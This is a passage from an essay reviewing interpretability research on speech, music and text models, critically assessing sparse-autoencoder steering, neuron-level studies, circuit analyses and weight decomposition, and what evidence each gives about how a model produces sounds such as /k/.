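The effects are large, and two of the features work in both directions. The gender feature changed the perceived gender for both male and female reference voices. This is good evidence that the three features can control the speech, and much stronger evidence than the labels provide.

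It's harder to say what these features do in ordinary speech, partly because how strong steering is at α = 60 depends on how Koriagin and colleagues calculated *m*, which they describe only as an activation scale. If *m* is a feature's average activation when it fires, steering adds 60 times that amount, which would be an extreme intervention. If *m* is the average over all tokens, including those where the feature doesn't fire, the intervention would be mild. An average feature fires on only about 0.3 percent of tokens, so steering would add about a fifth of its usual activation when it fires.

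They also chose the three features partly by steering candidates on a few samples and keeping those that changed the measured property, so the results don't show how many of the other 16,381 features would work. Steering random features with the same strength would have been a useful comparison, especially for laughter, since a laughter detector might also respond to damaged speech.

Koriagin and colleagues say that changing the speech rate preserved the words, but they report no word error rate. The voiced speech may have lasted 10.57 seconds only because the model spoke slowly, or partly because it repeated some syllables. A transcript would show whether it repeated any.

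### The part of the activation that the SAE leaves out

Steering also replaces the original vector with the SAE's imperfect reconstruction. At layer 20, the reconstruction accounts for 82 percent of the variation in the activations, the lowest of any layer measured, and it is less accurate for speech tokens than for text tokens. Every steered token therefore loses some information unrelated to the chosen feature.

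If the unsteered speech also went through the SAE, comparing the two would separate this loss from the effect of the feature. Koriagin and colleagues don't say whether it did. A simple way to avoid the problem is to add only the change in the reconstruction to the original vector *x*:

*x*′ = *x* + *D*(*z*′ − *z*).

This keeps everything the SAE failed to capture, though losing that information may not matter much in practice. When Aparin and colleagues inserted an SAE into the last layer of Whisper's encoder without steering anything, the word error rate rose only from 5.1 to 5.2 percent. But Whisper is a speech recogniser, and a generator's mistakes can build up because each token it produces becomes part of its next input.

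### Detecting laughter and causing it

A feature can be good at producing a property without being the best at detecting it. Koriagin and colleagues also trained probes to distinguish laughter from neutral speech. A probe on the whole residual stream separated the two perfectly at layer 20 (AUROC 1.000). A probe on only the best single SAE feature scored 0.929 at layer 16 but 0.695 at layer 20, the layer they used for steering.

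The perfect score may exaggerate how well the model represents laughter. All the laughter clips came from one dataset and all the neutral clips from another, so the probe could have learned differences in recording conditions. The probes for emotion and accent have the same weakness. A fairer test would use neutral and laughing clips from the same speakers and microphones.

### Nobody has steered the /k/ feature

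The phoneme and word features are the most relevant for explaining how the model pronounces a word, but the study does not report steering any of them. The /k/ feature may therefore help produce a /k/, or it may only respond to a /k/ that the model has already generated.

The steering method also suits laughter, gender and speech rate better than phonemes. It applies the same push to every speech token, which makes sense for a property that lasts through a sentence. A /k/ lasts only two or three tokens, so pushing the whole sentence towards /k/ would probably damage the speech without showing much about the feature's normal role.

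A better experiment would raise the feature only at the steps that generate the first consonant of "tap" and check whether the output becomes "cap". Lowering it at the start of "cap" would test whether the model needs it to produce /k/. The experimenter should then repeat both tests with features for similar sounds, such as /t/ and /g/, and with random features that are equally active.

### Emotion features in IndexTTS2

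Du and colleagues steered emotion in IndexTTS2 and included a comparison with random features. IndexTTS2's language model has a residual stream of 1,280 numbers, wider than CosyVoice 3's, but they don't say how many parameters it has. Their sparse autoencoder has 4,096 features, 32 of which are active for each token.

They trained it on 56,000 generated utterances, one for each combination of 400 texts, 20 voices and seven emotions. To find features for anger, they generated more sentences in pairs, with the same text and voice but either an angry or a neutral reference recording. They scored each feature by the share of angry utterances in which it fired at least once, minus the share of neutral utterances in which it did.

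The top six features for anger all scored 1, meaning they fired in every angry utterance and in no neutral one. That could be because they respond to something in the angry reference recordings, whether or not the generated voice sounds angry, so steering is an important further test.

Du and colleagues increased all six features for an emotion together while the model generated neutral speech. Twenty listeners rated the results from 0 to 5:

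| Steering method | Intended emotion | Naturalness |
|---|---|---|
| Six selected SAE features | 3.22 | 3.49 |
| Six random SAE features | 1.82 | 3.22 |
| One direction for the average emotional difference | 3.10 | 3.38 |

The selected features clearly had a more specific effect than random ones. An automatic measure of similarity to angry speech showed a much smaller difference (0.912 against 0.892), so the listeners' judgments are better evidence. Lowering the selected features also made emotional speech more neutral, although for sadness, lowering random features worked almost as well on the automatic measure.

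The third row shows that emotion can be controlled without an SAE. The method uses a single direction, the average difference between activations for emotional and neutral speech, and listeners rated the results almost as highly as those from the SAE. With very strong steering, the SAE produced fewer word errors, at 0.57 percent compared with 2.86 percent for the single direction.

The SAE also lets researchers study the parts separately. Raising one selected feature increased average pitch from 168 to 191 hertz and a measure of loudness by 16 percent, with no clear change in duration. "Higher and louder" may describe this feature better than the name of an emotion. One feature was enough to steer speech consistently toward happiness, while anger and sadness needed several.

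The features researchers find also depend on the size of the dictionary. When Du and colleagues trained an SAE with a larger dictionary of 10,240 features, it reconstructed the activations more accurately but split emotion across more features. They kept the smaller dictionary because it was easier to interpret, so the count of six features for anger is partly a result of that choice. They also steered six features in a second text-to-speech system, LLaSA, and again moved the speech towards anger on the automatic measure.

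### Music models of two sizes

Small models may also contain less for an SAE to find. In *Discovering and Steering Interpretable Concepts in Large Generative Music Models*, Singh, Cherep and Maes (2025) trained SAEs on two versions of the music-generating transformer MusicGen, Small (about 300 million parameters) and Large (about 3.3 billion).

They used five layers of each model and four SAE settings per layer. They kept only features that were active in 1 to 25 percent of the music clips, because rarer features are hard to label and more common ones are unlikely to be specific. Of the 4,697 features that remained, only 170 came from the small model. Its most productive SAE had 32,768 features, of which 59 passed the filter.

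Singh and colleagues suggest that larger models organise music in a way that makes clear features easier to extract. But the filter measures how often a feature fires, not how clear its meaning is. Many features in the small model might have been filtered out because they respond to something common, such as a drumbeat, and so are active in more than a quarter of the clips. The same SAE settings might also suit one model better than the other.

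Steering was tested only in the large model, by generating music from the prompt "Simple melody" with and without a feature's direction added to the residual stream. Depending on the SAE, steering made the music more similar to the feature's strongest examples for 15 to 35 percent of features. Random changes would also sometimes increase the similarity, so this percentage alone doesn't show how many features steering works for.

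A listening test gives better evidence for the most successful features. Ten people each heard ten sets of clips and chose the version in each set that best matched a feature's example. Out of 100 choices, they picked the steered version 66 times, the unsteered version 17 times, and a version steered in a random direction 17 times. The test used features from the 50 that had responded best to steering, so it shows that some features can control the music but doesn't show whether a typical one can.

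### Features in the codes that represent sound

Researchers have also applied SAEs to audio codecs, which compress sound into codes and turn them back into sound. Many speech generators use these codes as tokens. Changing a codec's representation affects the sound more directly than changing CosyVoice 3's language model, but it can't show how a language model determines the content of speech.

Paek, Zang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Interpretable Features in Audio Latent Spaces via Sparse Autoencoders*, trained probes to read pitch, loudness and brightness from SAE features. The features came from two codecs, EnCodec and WavTokenizer, and from the compressed representation used by DiffRhythm, a music generator. The probes identified the correct pitch out of 66 possibilities 75 to 87 percent of the time. They were less accurate for loudness and brightness, although in EnCodec they identified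 the correct loudness out of 20 possibilities 56 to 63 percent of the time. In an example with a musical chord, adding a probe's weights to the SAE features changed the intended property and left the others mostly unchanged.

Researchers also used the probes to follow DiffRhythm as it turned random noise into music in 32 steps. Pitch settled first, at about step 21, then brightness, then loudness. Beguš and Zhou found the opposite order for pitch and loudness in WaveGAN's layers. The two results are compatible because DiffRhythm's order is across repeated passes through a network, while WaveGAN's is across successive layers. The loudness probes for DiffRhythm were also fairly inaccurate, which could make loudness appear to settle late.

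In *Towards Interpretable Framework for Neural Audio Codecs via Sparse Autoencoders*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026) tried to identify American and British accents from sparse autoencoder features in four codecs. In Mimi and SpeechTokenizer, whose training emphasises phonetic information, the accent information was mainly in which features were active. In EnCodec and DAC, how strongly the features activated was usually more informative. Checking only whether a feature is active could therefore miss much of the accent information in some codecs.

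In a second paper with the same main title, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested steering in five codecs. For each property, they selected 30 features linked to the original speaker group and 30 linked to the target group. They lowered the first set and raised the second wherever these features were already active. Steering from female to male worked in all five codecs, while results for age and accent varied. In Mimi, changing random features had smaller effects.

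Wang and colleagues compared steered speech with speech that had passed through the sparse autoencoder (SAE) without steering, to separate the effect of steering from that of imperfect reconstruction. Steering still generally increased word errors and made the speech sound worse. The features linked to gender or accent therefore probably carried information about the words too, so labels such as "male voice" would be incomplete.

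### Would another training run find the same features?

Aparin and colleagues tested how much an SAE's dictionary depends on the training run. They trained two SAEs with different random starting weights on each of several HuBERT layers. They counted two features as a match if both fired in more than half of the frames where either did.

| HuBERT layer | Features with a match, out of 6,144 | Share |
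|---|---|---|
| 1 | 419 | 7% |
| 4 | 1,768 | 29% |
| 7 | 2,930 | 48% |
| 10 | 4,295 | 70% |
| 12 | 3,164 | 51% |

They report in their summary that over half of the features recur, but in this table, which covers read speech, that is true only for layers 10 and 12. For recordings of everyday sounds, the share was below half at every layer shown. For Whisper, they compared the final SAE with an earlier stage of the same training run, which gives little evidence about whether features would recur in a separate run started from scratch. HuBERT and Whisper shared very few features, with at most 180 matches at any of these layers.

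An unmatched feature can still be meaningful. One SAE might have a single feature for /k/ while another has separate features for /k/ before different vowels, each overlapping too little with the broad feature to count as a match. But a claim that the model has "a feature for /k/" is much more convincing if several SAEs contain one. Koriagin and colleagues don't report such a test for CosyVoice 3, so nobody knows whether feature 1225, labelled /k/, would reappear in another SAE.

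### Single neurons compared with SAE features

A neuron is part of the speech model, so it stays the same however often researchers analyse it. They can also change one neuron without replacing the rest of the layer's output. But a neuron may respond to several sounds, which a sparse autoencoder (SAE) might separate.

There is still very little evidence about single neurons in text-to-speech models. Zhao and colleagues describe their March 2026 work as the first neuron-level study of emotion control in large audio-language models that generate speech. The models they studied are much larger than CosyVoice 3's and take speech as input. No comparable study seems to exist for a text-to-speech model with half a billion parameters or fewer.

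Zhao and colleagues selected neurons using only outputs that expressed the intended emotion and kept the original words. This is a useful precaution for small models too. If a model instructed to sound angry produces a calm voice, its activations may reflect the instruction more than the sound. The researchers tested Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, MiniCPM-o 4.5 and Kimi-Audio, and report that the effects carried over to speakers they hadn't used to choose the neurons.

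Both neurons and SAE features can therefore affect emotion more than random units do, but the studies don't show which method is better. Zhao and colleagues measured how often a classifier recognised the intended emotion, while Du and colleagues measured similarity to emotional speech and asked listeners for ratings. The two studies also used different models and intervention strengths.

CosyVoice 3 would be a good model for directly comparing neurons with SAE features. Researchers could use the same aligned recordings to choose neurons and SAE features for /k/, then change each set during "tap" and "cap". Both interventions would need to change the residual stream by the same amount. Otherwise, one method could appear more effective only because its intervention was larger.

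## Does knowing what each unit responds to explain how the model works?

A researcher who calls a unit in CosyVoice 3 "the /k/ unit" could be making any of three claims, which need different evidence. The first is that the unit's activity shows when a /k/ occurs. The second is that changing the unit changes the /k/. The third is that the researcher knows how the model uses the unit to turn the written word "cap" into speech that begins with a /k/.

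| Claim | Evidence needed | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The unit carries information about the sound | Its activation predicts the sound in new speech | CosyVoice 3's /k/ feature, tentatively |
| The unit affects the sound | Changing the unit changes the sound as expected | CosyVoice 3's laughter feature |
| We know the steps that produce the sound | A description of what each unit reads, what it passes on and how the units combine | Two neurons in a network that compares numbers, described below |

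Nobody seems to have worked out these steps for even one phoneme in WaveGAN or CosyVoice 3.

### What it means to know the steps

A clear example comes from *AlgZoo* (January 2026), a collection of tiny networks that the Alignment Research Center trained on simple tasks. One network, with 16 neurons, reads ten numbers one at a time and was trained to give the position of the second-largest.

Neurons 2 and 4 keep track of the largest number so far. At each step, they approximately compute

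new neuron 2 = ReLU(neuron 2 + neuron 4)

new neuron 4 = ReLU(input − neuron 2 − neuron 4).

Both start at zero. If the first three numbers are 0.5, 1.2 and 0.8, the neurons take these values:

| Input | Neuron 2 | Neuron 4 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.2 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 0 | 1.2 |

The sum is always the largest number so far, or zero if every number has been negative. Someone who only watched neuron 4 might label it "new record", because it fires whenever a number is larger than all the earlier ones. The label would be correct, but it leaves out that the activation is how much the number exceeded the old record, and that neuron 2 adds this amount to its own total at the next step. With the equations, we can calculate both neurons' activations for any sequence.

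### How a network tells "mug" from "gum"

"Mug" and "gum" contain the same three phonemes in opposite order. To tell them apart, a network has to store each phoneme's position as well as its identity. *Binding Phoneme Identity to Position in Neural Models and the Human Brain* (Momeni, Fried and colleagues, 2026) studies how a small network does this.

They used the word-repetition network from Dager and colleagues' ablation experiment. Its 128-unit encoder reads a word one phoneme at a time, from a set of 42, and its decoder then reproduces the phonemes as symbols, not sound. The network also repeats made-up words correctly 97 percent of the time, so it must be able to store new combinations of phonemes.

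Each encoder unit holds two numbers, a memory called the cell state and an output called the hidden state, which gives 256 numbers in total. Momeni and colleagues subtracted these 256 numbers before each phoneme from the same numbers after it:

Δ*z*ᵢ = *z*ᵢ − *z*ᵢ₋₁.

This change is a vector whose size was largest for the first phoneme and shrank for later ones. In three untrained encoders, the size stayed about the same across phonemes, so the shrinking comes from training.

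Two consonants tended to change the state in similar directions, as did two vowels, while the directions for a consonant and a vowel were nearly at right angles. The direction for a given phoneme also turned as its position changed, so it was similar at neighbouring positions and almost at right angles at distant ones. Momeni and colleagues call this pattern a spiral. Under an earlier proposal, the "onion hypothesis", only the size of the change marks position.

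### Why labels for single units would miss the pattern

A simplified example with two units shows the difficulty. Suppose each phoneme changes the units by the amounts below. At each later position, the change shrinks to 70 percent of its previous size and turns by 45 degrees.

| Phoneme and position | Change in unit A | Change in unit B |
|---|---|---|
| /m/, first | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| /m/, second | 0.49 | 0.49 |
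| /m/, third | 0.00 | 0.49 |
| /g/, first | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| /g/, second | −0.49 | 0.49 |
| /g/, third | −0.49 | 0.00 |

Unit B rises by 0.49 for an /m/ in second or third position and for a /g/ in second position, so unit B alone can't distinguish these three cases. Unit A's strongest examples would all be words beginning with /m/, but labelling it "/m/" would be misleading because it doesn't respond to an /m/ in third position. Together, the two units distinguish all six cases.

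They also distinguish the words. Without the vowel, which adds the same amount to both, "mug" totals (0.51, 0) and "gum" totals (0, 1.49). If the changes didn't shrink or turn, both words would total (1, 1).

Momeni and colleagues didn't test single units, so some units in the real network might still have simple labels. But a shared code like this would fit the earlier finding that removing a single unit usually caused few errors.

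### Testing the pattern by replacing one phoneme

To find out whether the network uses this pattern, Momeni and colleagues changed the encoder's final state and left the decoder alone. For example, they tried to turn "ant" into "ast" by replacing the /n/ with an /s/:

*z*′ = *z* + φ(*p*) ⊙ (*x*_new − *x*_old).

Here *x*_old and *x*_new are vectors for the two phonemes, and φ(*p*) adjusts the difference between them for position *p*. In the spiral version, φ(*p*) shrinks and rotates the difference. The researchers trained φ to make the edits work, then counted how often the decoder produced exactly the intended phonemes.

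| Assumed code for position | Real word changed to a made-up one | Made-up word changed to a real one |
|---|---|---|
| Size and rotation (spiral) | 72% | 93% |
| Size only (onion) | 63% | 90% |
| A separate part of the state for each position | 0% | 10% |

Removing the rotation from the spiral version lowered its score on made-up words from 72 to 64 percent, so the rotation helps. Its advantage almost disappeared when both words were real, and the spiral and onion versions both worked more than 99 percent of the time.

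The spiral is also an incomplete description of the code. Even a version with far fewer restrictions on how φ could vary with position reached only 78 percent on made-up words. The unedited network could repeat all of these words, so the edits caused the failures. One possible reason is that the change a phoneme causes also depends on its neighbours, which none of these formulas takes into account. The spiral version's success rate rose from 72 to 87 percent when the researchers left out words containing three-phoneme sequences that never occurred in training.

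They also found editing only the cell state worked almost as well as editing everything, while editing only the hidden state never worked. A researcher who recorded just the hidden state might find phoneme information there and wrongly assume the decoder relied on it.

This study comes closer to describing the model's steps than a list of what each unit responds to would, because it gives a rule for how the encoder combines phonemes and positions. It doesn't show which weights make the changes shrink and turn, or how the decoder recovers the phonemes. It also covers only one trained network.

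### About 100 neurons that control verb agreement

Single neurons can still be useful parts of an explanation. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that about 100 neurons were enough to control whether a text model, Llama 3.1 8B, matched a verb to its subject. That model is much larger than the speech generators, with 8 billion parameters and nearly 460,000 neurons.

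They gave the model pairs of sentence openings, such as "The parents" and "The parent", and measured how strongly it preferred "are" to "is". They used gradient attribution to score each neuron's effect on this preference. When calculating the gradient, they treated parts of the model's nonlinear functions as constant, which gave better rankings of the neurons than a more common method.

They ranked the neurons using 300 pairs for each of four types of sentence, then tested the ranking on 40 new pairs per type. First they kept the top neurons and set the others to their average activations. The result is the share of the model's preference that survives:

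(preference with the chosen neurons − preference with none) / (normal preference − preference with none).

They also did the reverse, setting only the chosen neurons to their averages to see whether the preference disappeared. With about 200 neurons chosen, nearly all of the preference remained when the other neurons were set to their averages, and almost none remained when the chosen ones were. SAE features worked about as well.

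This is strong evidence that a small set of neurons controls the choice, but the choice is narrow. The average activations of the other neurons may still carry what the sentences have in common, such as the fact that a verb comes next. A similar set of neurons in a speech model might determine whether a word begins with /s/ or /f/, but identifying them wouldn't explain how the model produces a consonant.

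The list also leaves out attention, which has to carry information from the subject to the verb when other words come between them, and it doesn't show how the neurons are connected. Starting with the top 1,000 neurons, Arora and colleagues needed around 100,000 connections to preserve just over 80 percent of the preference. They acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

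They came closer to identifying the steps the model takes by studying questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" They found 257 influential neurons and picked out 23 with especially meaningful descriptions, which formed six groups, including "Texas" and "say a capital". When they suppressed the "Texas" group, the model named the capitals of other states. Changing five of the six groups altered the model's top answer in this example. This supports the idea that the model goes from Dallas to Texas to Austin, but it doesn't explain what the other 234 neurons do.

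### Equally accurate networks with different circuits

An explanation of one network may not fit another that does the task equally well. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained 30 recurrent networks to track whether a sequence of zeros and ones contained an odd or even number of ones. All 30 were 100 percent accurate.

The researchers then replaced the activations of sets of units with the same units' activations from another sequence, to see whether the network would continue as if it had received that other sequence. In ten of the networks, the smallest set that did this at least 90 percent of the time had two units. In nineteen it had three, and in one it had four.

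The number of attention heads needed for a task also varied between text models. GPT-2 small needed three heads to complete a sentence with the right name, while five other models with the same architecture each needed two. This number also depends on the success rate required. At 95 percent, models that differed only in their random starting weights needed two or three heads.

Two WaveGANs could therefore produce equally convincing /s/ sounds in different ways. Researchers should repeat an analysis on several training runs before claiming that it explains how WaveGAN generators work.

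### A network with 432 parameters that is still not fully explained

The 16-neuron network from AlgZoo has only 432 parameters, but ARC could describe what just five of its neurons do. Besides tracking the largest number so far, some of these neurons track what the largest would be if one position were left out. This helps the network find the second-largest number, which becomes the largest when the actual largest is left out.

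ARC used the same idea to build a 22-neuron network by hand. It was 99 percent accurate, compared with 95.3 percent for the trained network, but it shows only one way to do the task. Most of the trained network's other 11 neurons have more connections, and ARC could not match most of the trained network's neurons to those in the hand-built one.

By ARC's unusually strict standard, an explanation should let us calculate a network's accuracy from its weights, without running the network on many examples and counting the mistakes. In practice, ARC compares the calculation with random testing that uses the same amount of computing. Full understanding also requires the explanation to leave very little about the network's success looking like a coincidence. ARC believes it has fully explained a network with 10 parameters and more or less explained one with 32. An explanation can be useful without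 meeting this standard, but WaveGAN has roughly 44,000 times as many parameters as the network ARC couldn't explain, so we shouldn't expect a small speech generator to be easy to explain.

Some networks are easier to explain. *Opening the AI black box* (Michaud, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes an automated method for turning a recurrent network into a Python program, which succeeded on 32 of 62 simple algorithmic tasks. One step converts the network's activations into whole numbers, which makes sense for tasks with a limited number of states. Loudness and pitch change continuously, so the method may not suit networks that generate sound.

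### The "Donkey Kong transistor"

Ablation can also give a misleading picture of a system we already understand. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, applied common neuroscience methods to a simulation of an early computer chip with 3,510 transistors. They removed transistors one at a time and checked whether the chip could still start the video games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

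Removing any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, and removing any one of another 1,565 had no effect. Some of the others were needed for only one game, but calling one of them a "Donkey Kong transistor" would wrongly imply that it is specialised for that game. Each transistor is part of a simple operation, such as adding two numbers, that happens to be essential for some games and not others.

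A speech researcher could make the same mistake by testing a unit with only a few words. If removing the unit ruins "spit" but not "map" or "seven", it might seem to be a unit for "spit", even though it helps with any /s/ followed by a stop. Jonas and Kording suggest that removing transistors would have been more informative if they could have made the chip repeat a single operation. For speech, nonwords such as "spa-spa-spa" would come closer to isolating one operation than whole sentences do.

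The comparison has limits. A game's instructions are in its program, and the same chip can run any game. A speech generator has no separate program, so whatever it has learned about words must be in its weights. Some of its units could therefore be much more specialised than any transistor.

We don't always need to explain every part of a system to understand it. Engineers understand the chip in terms of larger components, such as circuits that store or add numbers. The two groups of feature maps that Beguš and Zhou found in WaveGAN could be a first step towards identifying such components, but their activity alone doesn't show what operation each group performs.

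### Taking apart the weights

Another approach is to divide up a network's weights instead of labelling its activations. Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, did this with a text model that has four layers and 67 million parameters. They split each of 24 weight matrices into simple pieces that add up to nearly the original matrix:

*W* ≈ *u*₁*v*₁ᵀ + *u*₂*v*₂ᵀ + *u*₃*v*₃ᵀ + …

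Given an input *x*, the first piece calculates *u*₁(*v*₁ · *x*). Here *v*₁ determines what the piece reads from the input, and *u*₁ determines what it adds to the output. A label based on activity leaves out both.

Many different sets of pieces could add up to the same matrix. Braun and colleagues therefore trained the pieces so that the model would need as few as possible for each token and removing any combination of the others would have little effect. About 10,000 pieces ended up in use, and the model needed an average of 205 of them per token.

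A component's activity can be a misleading guide to what it does. One component in an attention layer responds strongly to most linking verbs, such as "is" and "seems", but usually affects the model's output only if a word such as "it" or "there" comes earlier. This is because it has an effect only when a matching component is active at an earlier word. The label "linking verbs" would therefore be a poor description of what the component does, even though it accurately describes when the component is active. A unit for /k/ could similarly depend on a second unit that is active in only some words.

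The pieces don't reproduce the model perfectly. When Braun and colleagues kept only the ones that their method considered necessary for each token, the model's loss rose from 2.71 to 2.94, a level the original model had reached after about 12 percent of its training. Removing certain combinations of the supposedly unnecessary pieces can do much more damage. When the researchers searched long enough for the worst combinations, the model's predictions changed completely.

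Describing 10,000 pieces and their interactions is still a large task, and CosyVoice 3's language model is about seven times the size of this one. But the method is meant to explain the model's calculations, while an SAE describes only the activations they produce.

### What the language model's units can't explain about the sound

A complete explanation of CosyVoice 3's language model would cover only how it chooses speech tokens, which the decoder and vocoder then turn into sound. If we knew every step from the letter "c" to the tokens for a /k/, we still wouldn't know how the decoder produces the short burst of noise in the /k/, or how it fits that burst to a particular voice.

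Researchers can separate these contributions by running one saved sequence of tokens through the decoder with different reference voices. The language model's output is the same each time, so any differences in the sound must come from the later stages. They can also keep the voice fixed and change only the random noise that the decoder starts from.

Steering one feature in CosyVoice 3's language model changed the speaker's perceived gender. This effect could reach the sound only through the tokens, so the tokens must carry some information about the voice. It therefore isn't safe to assume that the language model handles the words and the decoder handles the voice.

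The decoder could also hide an effect. If an ablation replaces one token in a /k/ with an unsuitable one, the decoder might still produce a normal-sounding /k/, because it also uses the surrounding tokens. Comparing the tokens before and after the ablation would show that the language model's output had changed, even if listeners heard no difference. The network that Momeni and colleagues studied produces phoneme symbols, which avoids these complications, but their explanation therefore doesn't cover how sound is produced.

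### When a partial explanation is good enough

A partial explanation can still help us predict or control what a model does. Someone who wants CosyVoice 3 to laugh can use a feature that reliably produces laughter without knowing every step between the feature and the sound.

But being able to control a model is weak evidence of understanding it. In IndexTTS2, steering with the average difference between emotional and neutral speech worked almost as well as steering with carefully selected SAE features. That average can be calculated without knowing how the model produces emotion.

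Predicting new results is a better test. Suppose researchers think that a feature changes where the mouth closes during a stop consonant. Raising the feature should turn "tap" into "cap" and "pit" into "kit", but not change the first sound of "sip". They could write down predictions like these for 200 new words and nonwords in several voices before running the model. If the predictions are no more accurate than guessing that every first consonant will become a /k/, the explanation adds nothing to the label. The researchers should also predict what happens when they change two features at once, because the features' separate effects don't show how they interact.

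Before testing seven text models of up to 7.6 billion parameters, He and colleagues recorded their claims about the models' circuits and the number of interventions they expected each test to need. The tests confirmed 220 of 223 claims, and 89 percent needed a number of interventions within the predicted range. The claims were mostly about how many components carry an answer, so the tests examined where the information is more than how the model calculates the answer.

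Researchers could test an explanation of the steps by replacing the units with a short program based on it. Jonas and Kording describe a similar standard for brain research, which is understanding a region well enough to replace it with an artificial part. In CosyVoice 3, the program would calculate the activations of the units involved in /k/ from the inputs those units normally receive. If the model still pronounced new words correctly with the program in place, but mispronounced them with the units set to their average activations, the explanation would have captured what those units contribute to the /k/.
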